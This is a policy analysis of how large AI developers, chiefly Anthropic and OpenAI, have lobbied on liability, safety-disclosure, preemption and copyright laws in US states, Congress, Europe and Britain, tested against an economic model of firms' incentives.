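Business customers may give a large developer some reason to accept liability. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A business without this cover may want its AI supplier to promise to pay for such damage. That promise is worth more from a company valued at hundreds of billions than from a start-up, which can pay only what it has. Liability could therefore win the large developer some customers, although it would need a great many to recover $100 million a year.

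Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, tested which developers could pay a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. On the 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, while many start-ups would plausibly go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money. Both have since grown enormously, but the securities filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) also lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, so high revenue doesn't guarantee that money would be available for victims.

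Every developer is judgment-proof for a large enough disaster, meaning it couldn't pay all the damages. If the invented firm with $30 billion in assets caused $300 billion of harm, it would lose no more than if it had caused $30 billion, so it has no financial reason to care how far the harm exceeds its assets. *Noema's Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this point about AI systems that might kill a million people. The article proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. A bankrupt company can't pay those either, so courts would have to impose them for smaller accidents that the company survives.

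A large developer may therefore resist liability for catastrophes less than the size of the danger would suggest, and liability for everyday harm more. Trout objects that Shavell's model counts only a company's present assets, when bankruptcy would also cost the owners their future profits. For a fast-growing AI company, those could be worth far more. On that view, a large developer has more reason to oppose liability that could bankrupt it than its balance sheet suggests.

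One kind of liability rule does favour rich firms, namely a requirement to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance before doing anything dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements may improve decisions about risk but may also undesirably keep out firms with few assets. If the law required $1 billion in assets to release a model, a large developer would already comply, while a small rival would have to close.

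### Reasons to accept a costly rule

So far the large developer has compared each rule with having no rule, but in a real legislature the alternative may be a rule that costs it more. If a developer expects either a duty that costs $5 million to meet or $100 million of liability, supporting the duty saves it $95 million even if no rival closes. Its support would be self-interested, but it wouldn't be evidence of a plan to keep competitors out.

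Competition can also stop firms from taking precautions they would like to take. Suppose two developers are about to release new models, and three more months of testing would save each of them $200 million in expected accident costs. A developer that waited alone would lose $500 million in profit to the other, so neither will wait voluntarily. If a law made both wait, each would lose only $50 million in profit and come out $150 million ahead.

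Trout thinks this race matters more than judgment-proofness. Competition encourages companies to fix a chatbot's everyday mistakes because doing so wins customers, but preparing for a rare catastrophe wins hardly any. Trout cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release.

An accident at one company can also damage the others. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that the public would judge them together, so they set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Trout argues that compulsory insurance could force AI developers into a similar arrangement and might raise their profits by preventing such a disaster. But a shared reputation can also give companies a reason to keep damaging facts quiet. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and embarrassing facts began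 emerging, other operators pressed for a settlement.

A developer that supports a rule because of the AI race should care most about whether it binds the other leading firms, including foreign ones. It would not object to exempting a company with $50 million in revenue that isn't in the race, whereas a developer looking for a barrier to entry would want that company included. A developer's position on exemptions is therefore better evidence of its motive than its general support for regulation.

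Companies may also want one law in place of many. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. These covered subjects as varied as deepfakes and biased decision-making, so no single developer had to comply with all of them, but developers still need lawyers to read each new law. If 20 states each impose a separate $1 million compliance cost, replacing their laws with a federal one that costs $8 million saves a developer $12 million, even if the federal law is stricter than any of them. A company that only wants uniformity should therefore accept a strict federal standard, whereas one that wants federal law to remove state rules without replacing them is seeking less regulation.

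Rules can help careful sellers when customers can't tell them from careless ones. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners know how risky restaurants are on average but can't judge any particular kitchen, so a restaurant that cleans more thoroughly can't charge more for it, and restaurants in general stay too dirty. Published inspections would let the clean restaurant profit from its effort. Trout argues that business customers have similar trouble judging AI systems because they are complex and change quickly. A developer that thinks its models are safer than its rivals' should therefore want independent audits with public results. This motive applies to risks that customers bear themselves, and it gives a developer little reason to protect bystanders, whose safety customers may not pay for.

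Finally, some people at these companies may believe that the rules are right. Trout takes the founders' statements about danger seriously and cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. Staff have influence too. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in November 2023 when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, although they were defending Altman, not a safety rule. Sincere belief doesn't determine what a company will do, because someone who expects AI to decide humanity's future may want strict laws, or may want to win the race so that nobody less responsible does.

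### What to expect from each type of rule

The predictions below assume that a company wants profit, judges a rule's effects correctly, and compares the rule with having no rule. "Tolerate" means the company may ask for changes but won't spend much to defeat the rule. Actions that take money or effort are better evidence than statements, because a company that expects a bill to fail can praise it without giving anything up. Conduct that contradicts a prediction suggests that the company has one of the other motives or expects something worse if the rule fails.

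| Type of rule | Prediction | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance cost for every developer | Support if it removes enough rivals, otherwise tolerate | Paying for a campaign to defeat it, or asking legislators to exempt small firms |
| Duty that binds only firms above $500 million in revenue | Tolerate | Spending far more to defeat it than it would cost to obey, or pressing for a stricter version |
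| Reporting duty with capped fines | Tolerate | Fighting it as hard as uncapped liability |
| Liability for negligence | Tolerate | Seeking immunity that covers careless conduct |
| Strict liability without a cap | Oppose | Working to pass it without asking for a cap or safe harbour |
| Compulsory insurance or minimum assets, with liability otherwise unchanged | Support if the company already qualifies | Opposing it when small rivals could not qualify |
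| Flat data-licence fee | Support a low fee that rivals can't afford, oppose a high one | Opposing the low fee, or asking for a discount for small firms |
| Data-licence fee per work | Oppose | Supporting a fee that would apply to its own future training |
| Federal law that replaces state laws | Support, more strongly if the federal law is weak | Defending the states' power to set stricter rules |
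| Testing rule that binds every leading developer | Support if the race is what prevents testing, otherwise tolerate | Opposing a workable rule that covers its main competitors |

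## What AI firms have done about liability laws

Legislators in the United States and Europe have proposed most of the rules in that table, and the companies have responded with letters, testimony and bills of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most complete public records, and they often disagree with each other.

### California moves from liability to disclosure

California's SB 1047 (2024) combined safety requirements with liability for harm, and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut its model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. If a violation caused serious harm, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training.

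Early versions went further, and Anthropic asked the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, to narrow them. A LessWrong forum discussion, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, quotes the company's July 2024 letter, which proposed "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Developers would choose their own precautions, and the state would hold them responsible for catastrophes that happened. Anthropic argued that the industry was still working out which precautions were best. It also wanted Wiener to drop a proposed state agency for the most advanced models.

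Anthropic asked the state to rely more on liability, even though it might one day have to pay damages itself. Shavell's comparison of liability with regulation supports Anthropic's position where developers know their models better than regulators do, but not where a catastrophe would cause more damage than a firm could pay for. One LessWrong commenter called Anthropic's proposal particularly concerning.

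Wiener accepted much of it in August 2024. The amended bill created no new agency and no longer let the attorney general seek penalties for poor safety practices unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

OpenAI opposed even the amended bill, arguing that Congress should make such rules and that the bill would drive talent and companies out of California. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so leaving would not help. He added that it would only formalise safety tests developers had already promised to perform. That is a fair answer to complaints about the cost of testing, but the bill would also have exposed companies to lawsuits by the attorney general,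 which a voluntary promise does not.

Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Meta objected that the developer of a freely downloadable model can't control how others use it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out liability for catastrophes. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill's "measure of legislative restraint", according to AiNews' *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition*.

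Anthropic said in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025) that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading companies already followed. A company that already publishes the documents the bill requires gives up little by supporting it, and gains assurance that competitors can't stop publishing theirs. Anthropic also praised the bill's exemptions for start-ups, so it was probably not trying to shut out small rivals.

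OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The company's head of global affairs made the proposal in a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI wanted to avoid proving the same thing to several governments. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique published on Substack, calls the request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company picks the rules that suit it best. The critique has a point. Californians could have learned less about developers' safety practices under OpenAI's proposal than under SB 53, because developers send their EU safety documents mainly to officials in Brussels and federal testing agreements were voluntary.

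The final law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted: it lets state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. OpenAI welcomed this as a step towards harmonising state and federal rules, and Meta called the law a positive step.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 shortly before it passed, by removing a requirement for outside audits and narrowing the protections for whistleblowers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the second change. The protections now cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a danger would have to rely on general employment law. Technology trade groups had lobbied against the bill, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused either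 change.

### New York reduces its penalties

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, was stricter than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Anthropic did not endorse the bill. Jack Clark, one of its founders, called some of the key definitions too broad or unclear and doubted that a company would get a chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state punished it. He also warned that large fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. Supporters answered, correctly going by the bill's text, that it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, so it would not affect a typical start-up. Some of Anthropic's usual allies accused the company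 of misrepresenting the bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and called for a federal law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

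The companies gave their approval after the expensive provisions were removed. Even the original fine would have been only 0.1% of a year's sales for a developer with $10 billion in revenue. The prohibition could have cost far more, because delaying a new model by a few months can cost a company billions of dollars in business.

### Illinois considers immunity

In February 2026 the Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have reduced developers' liability for the worst disasters. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as the bill was titled, would have shielded a developer from liability for a critical harm that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests.

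A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Suppose a developer carelessly overlooks a flaw in its safeguards, and a terrorist uses the model to make a pathogen that seriously injures 150 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims could recover damages by proving that the carelessness caused their injuries. Under SB 3444, they would have to prove recklessness, which usually means the developer knew about a serious risk and disregarded it. If the pathogen injured only 90 people, the safe harbour wouldn't apply and carelessness would be enough, so the developer could owe millions of dollars for the smaller disaster but nothing for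 the larger one.

The conditions for this protection were easy to meet. A developer could redact trade secrets from its documents. It didn't have to publish new documents for a model it reasonably expected to be no more dangerous than one it had already evaluated. If it had a similar protocol, it could also qualify by accepting the EU's code or giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Lehane had asked California to recognise the same two routes. OpenAI had already signed the EU's code and a federal testing agreement, so it would have had little new to do.

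OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, testified that inconsistent state requirements "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). A spokesperson said the bill focused on reducing serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Inconsistency is a better argument for uniform reporting rules than for immunity, because negligence law is already similar in most states and the bill would have made Illinois an exception.

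Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities typically have to pay for harm regardless of their state of mind. Gabriel Weil, who has helped legislators in New York and Rhode Island with bills that would increase developers' liability, called OpenAI's position "pretty indefensible" because the bill gave near-total protection in exchange for very little.

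American nuclear law, which defenders of limited liability often cite, gives victims much more protection than SB 3444. Nuclear operators are liable regardless of intent, and they pay into a common insurance pool that covers claims beyond each plant's own policy. PPC Land notes that the insurance pools paid roughly $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident. SB 3444 had no insurance requirement. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, suggested adding one, partly because it would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are.

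The bill also lacked political support. The campaign group Secure AI Project, which opposed it, said that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. In April 2026 Cunningham wrote that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief. The Senate never voted on the bill. According to the Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026), it returned to the Assignments committee on 22 May after missing several deadlines. OpenAI's statements had shifted in April towards penalties like those in California and New York, and the company later disavowed the safe harbour.

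Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The child-safety liability would have burdened Anthropic less than OpenAI, because Anthropic requires users of its own chatbot to be adults. OpenAI has also supported child-safety rules. In *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), a letter about California's bill on companion chatbots, it strongly endorsed safeguards that built on measures already in its products. Both companies seem most comfortable with laws that require practices they have already adopted.

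Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, would have widened liability by applying product liability law to AI systems. This would have settled whether software counts as a product in Illinois. A business that used someone else's system would have been liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system, or if it caused the harm by deliberately misusing the system in violation of its warranty terms.

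The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. California had removed an audit requirement in 2025.

In August 2026, OpenAI cited the Illinois law as a model when it wrote to Massachusetts legislators, who were considering a requirement for outside evaluations every four months. It asked them to adopt something like Illinois's annual audit instead. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Google also opposed the proposal, while Anthropic supported it. The proposal was still being negotiated in early September.

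The price of the evaluations can't explain OpenAI's opposition. Even at $5 million each, three a year would cost 0.03% of annual revenue of $50 billion. OpenAI said it objected to "fragmented oversight", and staff time or delayed releases could matter more than auditors' fees. Anthropic would have faced the same burdens, so its support is better evidence of commitment than its endorsement of SB 53 was.

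### Congress considers replacing the state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google urged the White House to support federal preemption. OpenAI suggested that companies receive relief from state laws in return for voluntarily cooperating with the federal government. Google also argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse of their models when they have little control over how customers use them.

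That summer Congress considered stopping states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the freeze in a *New York Times* essay and asked for a federal transparency law instead, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports. Governors and attorneys general also objected to the freeze, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A later attempt to override state AI laws through a defence bill also failed.

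President Donald Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the SB 53 and RAISE requirements remained in place. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development.

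Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more substantial proposal. They released a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced a bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The bill would replace state laws on the most advanced models, but it would also require outside evaluators to assess those models and set standards for the evaluators. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a section-by-section review of the June draft, judged it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far. Some people who worry about dangerous AI will evidently accept preemption if the federal rules are good enough.

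That month, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) opposed preemption unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the strictest measures in the company's proposal. These included regular independent evaluations and penalties that would rise with a developer's worldwide revenue. Even then, Anthropic said, federal law should displace state law only on the specific matters it covered, and compliance should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption in its favour in lawsuits under state law. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported the position as a response to Trump's request for preemption.

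The framework would bind Anthropic itself, and its liability provisions are the opposite of those in SB 3444. It would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending, so small firms would be exempt.

In September the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' account of the talks. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

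The negotiators had published no text, so the effect on liability was uncertain. The new duty would strengthen negligence law if injured people could sue over a breach. But if only the government could enforce the duty, and the bill also displaced state claims, victims could have less legal recourse than before.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people following the talks thought this was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns. The financial news service Newsquawk later relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when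 disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require outside evaluators to check the most advanced models and to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

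Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Hashim points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was "viscerally angry" about the bill and objected that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

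Anthropic's draft would have overridden the main requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which cover public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. The FRONTIER Act would preempt much the same state laws, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

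Anthropic's draft bill was less favourable to developers on liability than the criticism might suggest. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a defence of the bill by Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the bill preserved state common law on liability and that its damage threshold did not absolve companies whose models did less harm. Someone injured by a model could therefore still sue for damages, since the bill's restrictions applied to stopping a model before it hurt anyone.

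Cimino defended preemption by citing federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. Those laws have affected victims very differently. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a nuclear company could owe punitive damages under state law even though only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In 2008 it held that federal approval of a medical device barred many state-law claims by injured patients. A federal AI law that didn't clearly protect lawsuits could have either effect.

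Critics also worried about the quality of the evaluations. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, and the companies could choose and pay them. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this problem by licensing evaluators. Anthropic's own June framework had warned about "evaluator shopping" and proposed that agencies rate evaluators and assign some at random. Hashim adds that the draft did not allow the Commerce Department to set standards, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

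Part of the draft did follow the framework, which had listed court enforcement as one way to prevent abuse of a power to block models. Anthropic had experienced such a power earlier in 2026, when it took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline after the Trump administration sent it an export-control directive. Hashim thinks this led the company to focus on protecting itself. Mowshowitz accepts that officials could abuse the power but would still let them stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, since some AI disasters would be irreversible.

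A spokesperson described the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Cimino then conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino added that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states unconstrained. That may be true, but in June Anthropic had said that states should keep their full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. The October draft offered Congress preemption in exchange for a weaker federal law than Anthropic had called for in June.

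Other members of Congress have proposed changing liability law directly. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over advice that professionals such as doctors and lawyers get from AI, if the developer published technical information about the model. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by late November 2026.

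### Europe drops one liability law and keeps another

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue under national negligence laws. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. For example, a job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring system might have obtained the records needed to find out why. In some cases courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output.

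The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement between governments and the European Parliament. Technology trade associations had pressed for the withdrawal, arguing that the AI Act and the revised product-liability rules already gave people enough protection and that a third law would add cost and confusion. Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the proposal in Parliament, replied that abandoning it would benefit only the big technology companies and leave everyone else with legal uncertainty.

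The industry got the result it wanted, but several national governments had also doubted that the directive was necessary, so it might have failed even without lobbying. The case would be clearer if internal Commission papers showed that officials had expected a deal until the companies intervened.

The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and its no-fault rule is stricter than the abandoned proposal. Countries can also no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defective products at €70 million. However, the directive covers only certain losses, mainly death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. The rejected job applicant would probably get nothing from it, and a company that lost contracts because of a false AI-generated statement couldn't use it.

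### How the record compares with the predictions

The table summarises the main positions up to early December 2026. A dash means that no other large developer took a prominent public position.

| Type of rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other large developers | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties with liability for catastrophes (SB 1047) | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Opposed | Google and Meta opposed, Musk supported | Tolerate |
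| Immunity for careless catastrophes (SB 3444) | Opposed | Supported, then disavowed | – | No campaign for immunity |
| Disclosure with capped fines (SB 53, final RAISE Act) | Supported | Sought another way to comply with SB 53, then welcomed both laws | Meta welcomed SB 53 | Tolerate |
| Outside evaluation every four months (Massachusetts) | Supported | Opposed, preferred annual audits | Google opposed | Tolerate |
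| Federal law replacing state laws | Demanded a strong federal law, then circulated a weaker one | Supported | Google supported | Support, especially if the federal law is weak |

The companies' response to disclosure laws fit the predictions best. These laws cost little to comply with, and the companies accepted them once legislators had removed the more expensive provisions. OpenAI and Google also behaved as expected on preemption. Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year freeze did not fit, since a company that wanted only lower costs would have welcomed the freeze.

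OpenAI's support for SB 3444 went against the prediction that a large developer would tolerate negligence liability, which assumed that a careful company would owe nothing. But a jury looking back at a disaster with 150 victims might decide that the company had missed a reasonable precaution, and the damages could threaten the whole company. Trout's point about future profits applies here, because the owners of a fast-growing developer have much more to lose than its present assets. Fear of such damages could also explain why OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047 even though its direct compliance costs were small relative to their revenue.

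Anthropic departed from the predictions in the other direction when it backed evaluations every four months and fines that rise with revenue. It may believe the risks are serious, want a law that makes its competitors slow down as well, or expect to pass the evaluations more easily than they would. Each of these motives would lead it to support rules for other large developers and exemptions for small ones, so its position on exemptions doesn't show which motives it has. The leaked draft is more informative, because it shows Anthropic accepting weaker rules when the government might have used stronger ones against it.

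## What AI firms have sought on the use of other people's data

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about liability but are on the same side over copyright. Both belong to a lobbying coalition that also includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They share a financial interest, because training on other people's work could be extremely expensive if the law doesn't treat it as fair use.

### The price of a book

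A developer that wants to train a model on a novel can download a pirated copy for free, buy a second-hand paperback for perhaps $10 and scan it, or pay for a licence. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal with an AI company, which news reports identified as Microsoft. A three-year licence was priced at $5,000 per title, about 500 times the price of the paperback, with half going to the author and half to the publisher.

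Other deals cover whole archives. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, and Amazon reportedly pays the *New York Times* $20–25 million a year. Some of these contracts also let the developer show users current articles, so those developers are paying for more than training data.

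Anthropic built part of its library by downloading more than seven million books from pirate sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court approved a $1.5 billion settlement with the copyright owners. The settlement covers roughly 500,000 works, or about $3,000 each before legal fees. Anthropic had good reason to settle, because American courts can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, which made the worst case $75 billion. The settlement equalled about a week's revenue at the rate Anthropic reported for October 2026, and it gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

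At HarperCollins's price, a three-year license for seven million books would cost $35 billion, while buying a $10 copy of each would cost $70 million. The real gap would be smaller, because a bulk buyer could negotiate and many of the pirated files were duplicates, but it would still be large enough to justify a great deal of lobbying.

### What the companies asked Washington for

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) replied that fair use for AI training was a matter of national security. It argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted material regardless of the law, so if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". It asked the government to weigh in on lawsuits that threatened "pro-innovation principles" and to try to stop other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American AI firms.

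Meta wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Such an order could have guided federal agencies, but it would not have bound the courts that decide copyright cases. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reports that Google asked for exceptions that would spare it "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder had accused AI chief executives of using regulation to shut out start-ups, also wanted the government to clarify how copyright applied to AI, and called access to training data the most important factor in global AI leadership.

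The large developers' coalition, AI Progress (2025), asked policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use and to reject statutory licensing, under which the law sets the terms and owners cannot refuse. Existing schemes of this kind may cover millions of works, but one for AI would have to pay royalties on billions, including anonymous and unclaimed works. This is a strong objection to paying every owner separately, but a weaker one to a levy on developers' revenue that a collecting society divides by sampling, as such societies already do with some music royalties.

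The July 2025 Action Plan did not mention fair use, which a Georgetown Law commentary called a surprising snub to the industry. Trump said at the launch that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for everything used to train their models. Officials then told *Politico* that the courts should decide whether training was legal, according to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025). In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House said it believed training was lawful but also asked Congress to leave the question to judges, according to Giella's *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026).

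In September 2026 the US Department of Justice supported OpenAI in court against the *New York Times*. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), it urged the judge to reject any argument that training on copyrighted text is illegal. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), this appears to be the government's first intervention in these cases, and the brief is only advisory.

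OpenAI had asked for this kind of help eighteen months earlier, but this doesn't prove that its request led to the brief. Trump had made American dominance in AI a policy in his first week back in office, and his officials may have needed no persuading. The brief conflicts with the view of the government's specialists. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that some training is fair use and some is not, and Trump tried to dismiss its head, Shira Perlmutter, the next day.

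OpenAI (2026) also argued in its own September filing that lost licence fees are not a harm the law recognises. This position is respectable, because if losing a fee always counted as harm, the owner could defeat any claim of fair use by offering to sell a licence. But the argument is awkward for OpenAI, which has bought licences from several publishers, because those purchases are evidence that a market exists.

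### What American courts have decided

Copyright owners have filed more than 150 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, according to a count cited by the Congressional Research Service, and the law remains unsettled. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge also approved of buying and scanning printed books, but not of keeping a library of pirated ones, so Anthropic faced damages. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge excused even the pirated downloads because Meta's purpose was training. However, he said the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence, and he suggested that a flood of competing AI-written books could defeat fair use in another case. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had copied a rival's summaries of legal cases to train a search tool. That decision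 may matter little for chatbots, because the tool did not generate new text. The main cases against OpenAI were still pending in November 2026.

### Britain's opt-out plan

British law lets people copy works for automated analysis without permission, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed extending this to companies unless the copyright owner opted out, as in the EU.

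The proposal would have helped developers, but some wanted more. OpenAI complained to the White House that an opt-out would create "the same regulatory barriers" as in the EU. Google (2025) told the British government that AI innovation had developed in countries with fair use or exceptions covering commercial use, such as Japan and Singapore. Musicians, writers and publishers objected that the proposal would make them police their own work across the internet. About 88% of the people who used the consultation's online form wanted developers to need a licence in every case, while 3% supported the government's plan. People chose whether to respond, so these figures reflect the strength of the creators' campaign more than public opinion.

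Members of the House of Lords then repeatedly amended a data bill to make developers disclose what they had copied. The government resisted, but it agreed to publish a report on copyright and AI. In that report, published in spring 2026, it dropped its preference for the opt-out exception without choosing a replacement. A law-firm article quoted by Currier (2026) describes the report as confirming how complex it is to balance the two sides' interests. A well-organised group of creators had at least delayed a looser law that some of the world's richest companies supported.

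### Personal data in Europe

Developers that copy web pages in bulk face data-protection law as well as copyright, because many pages contain information about identifiable people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using such information. A developer can't realistically ask everyone mentioned on a billion web pages for consent, so it relies on "legitimate interests". This basis allows a company to use the information without consent if its interest is genuine, the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh that interest.

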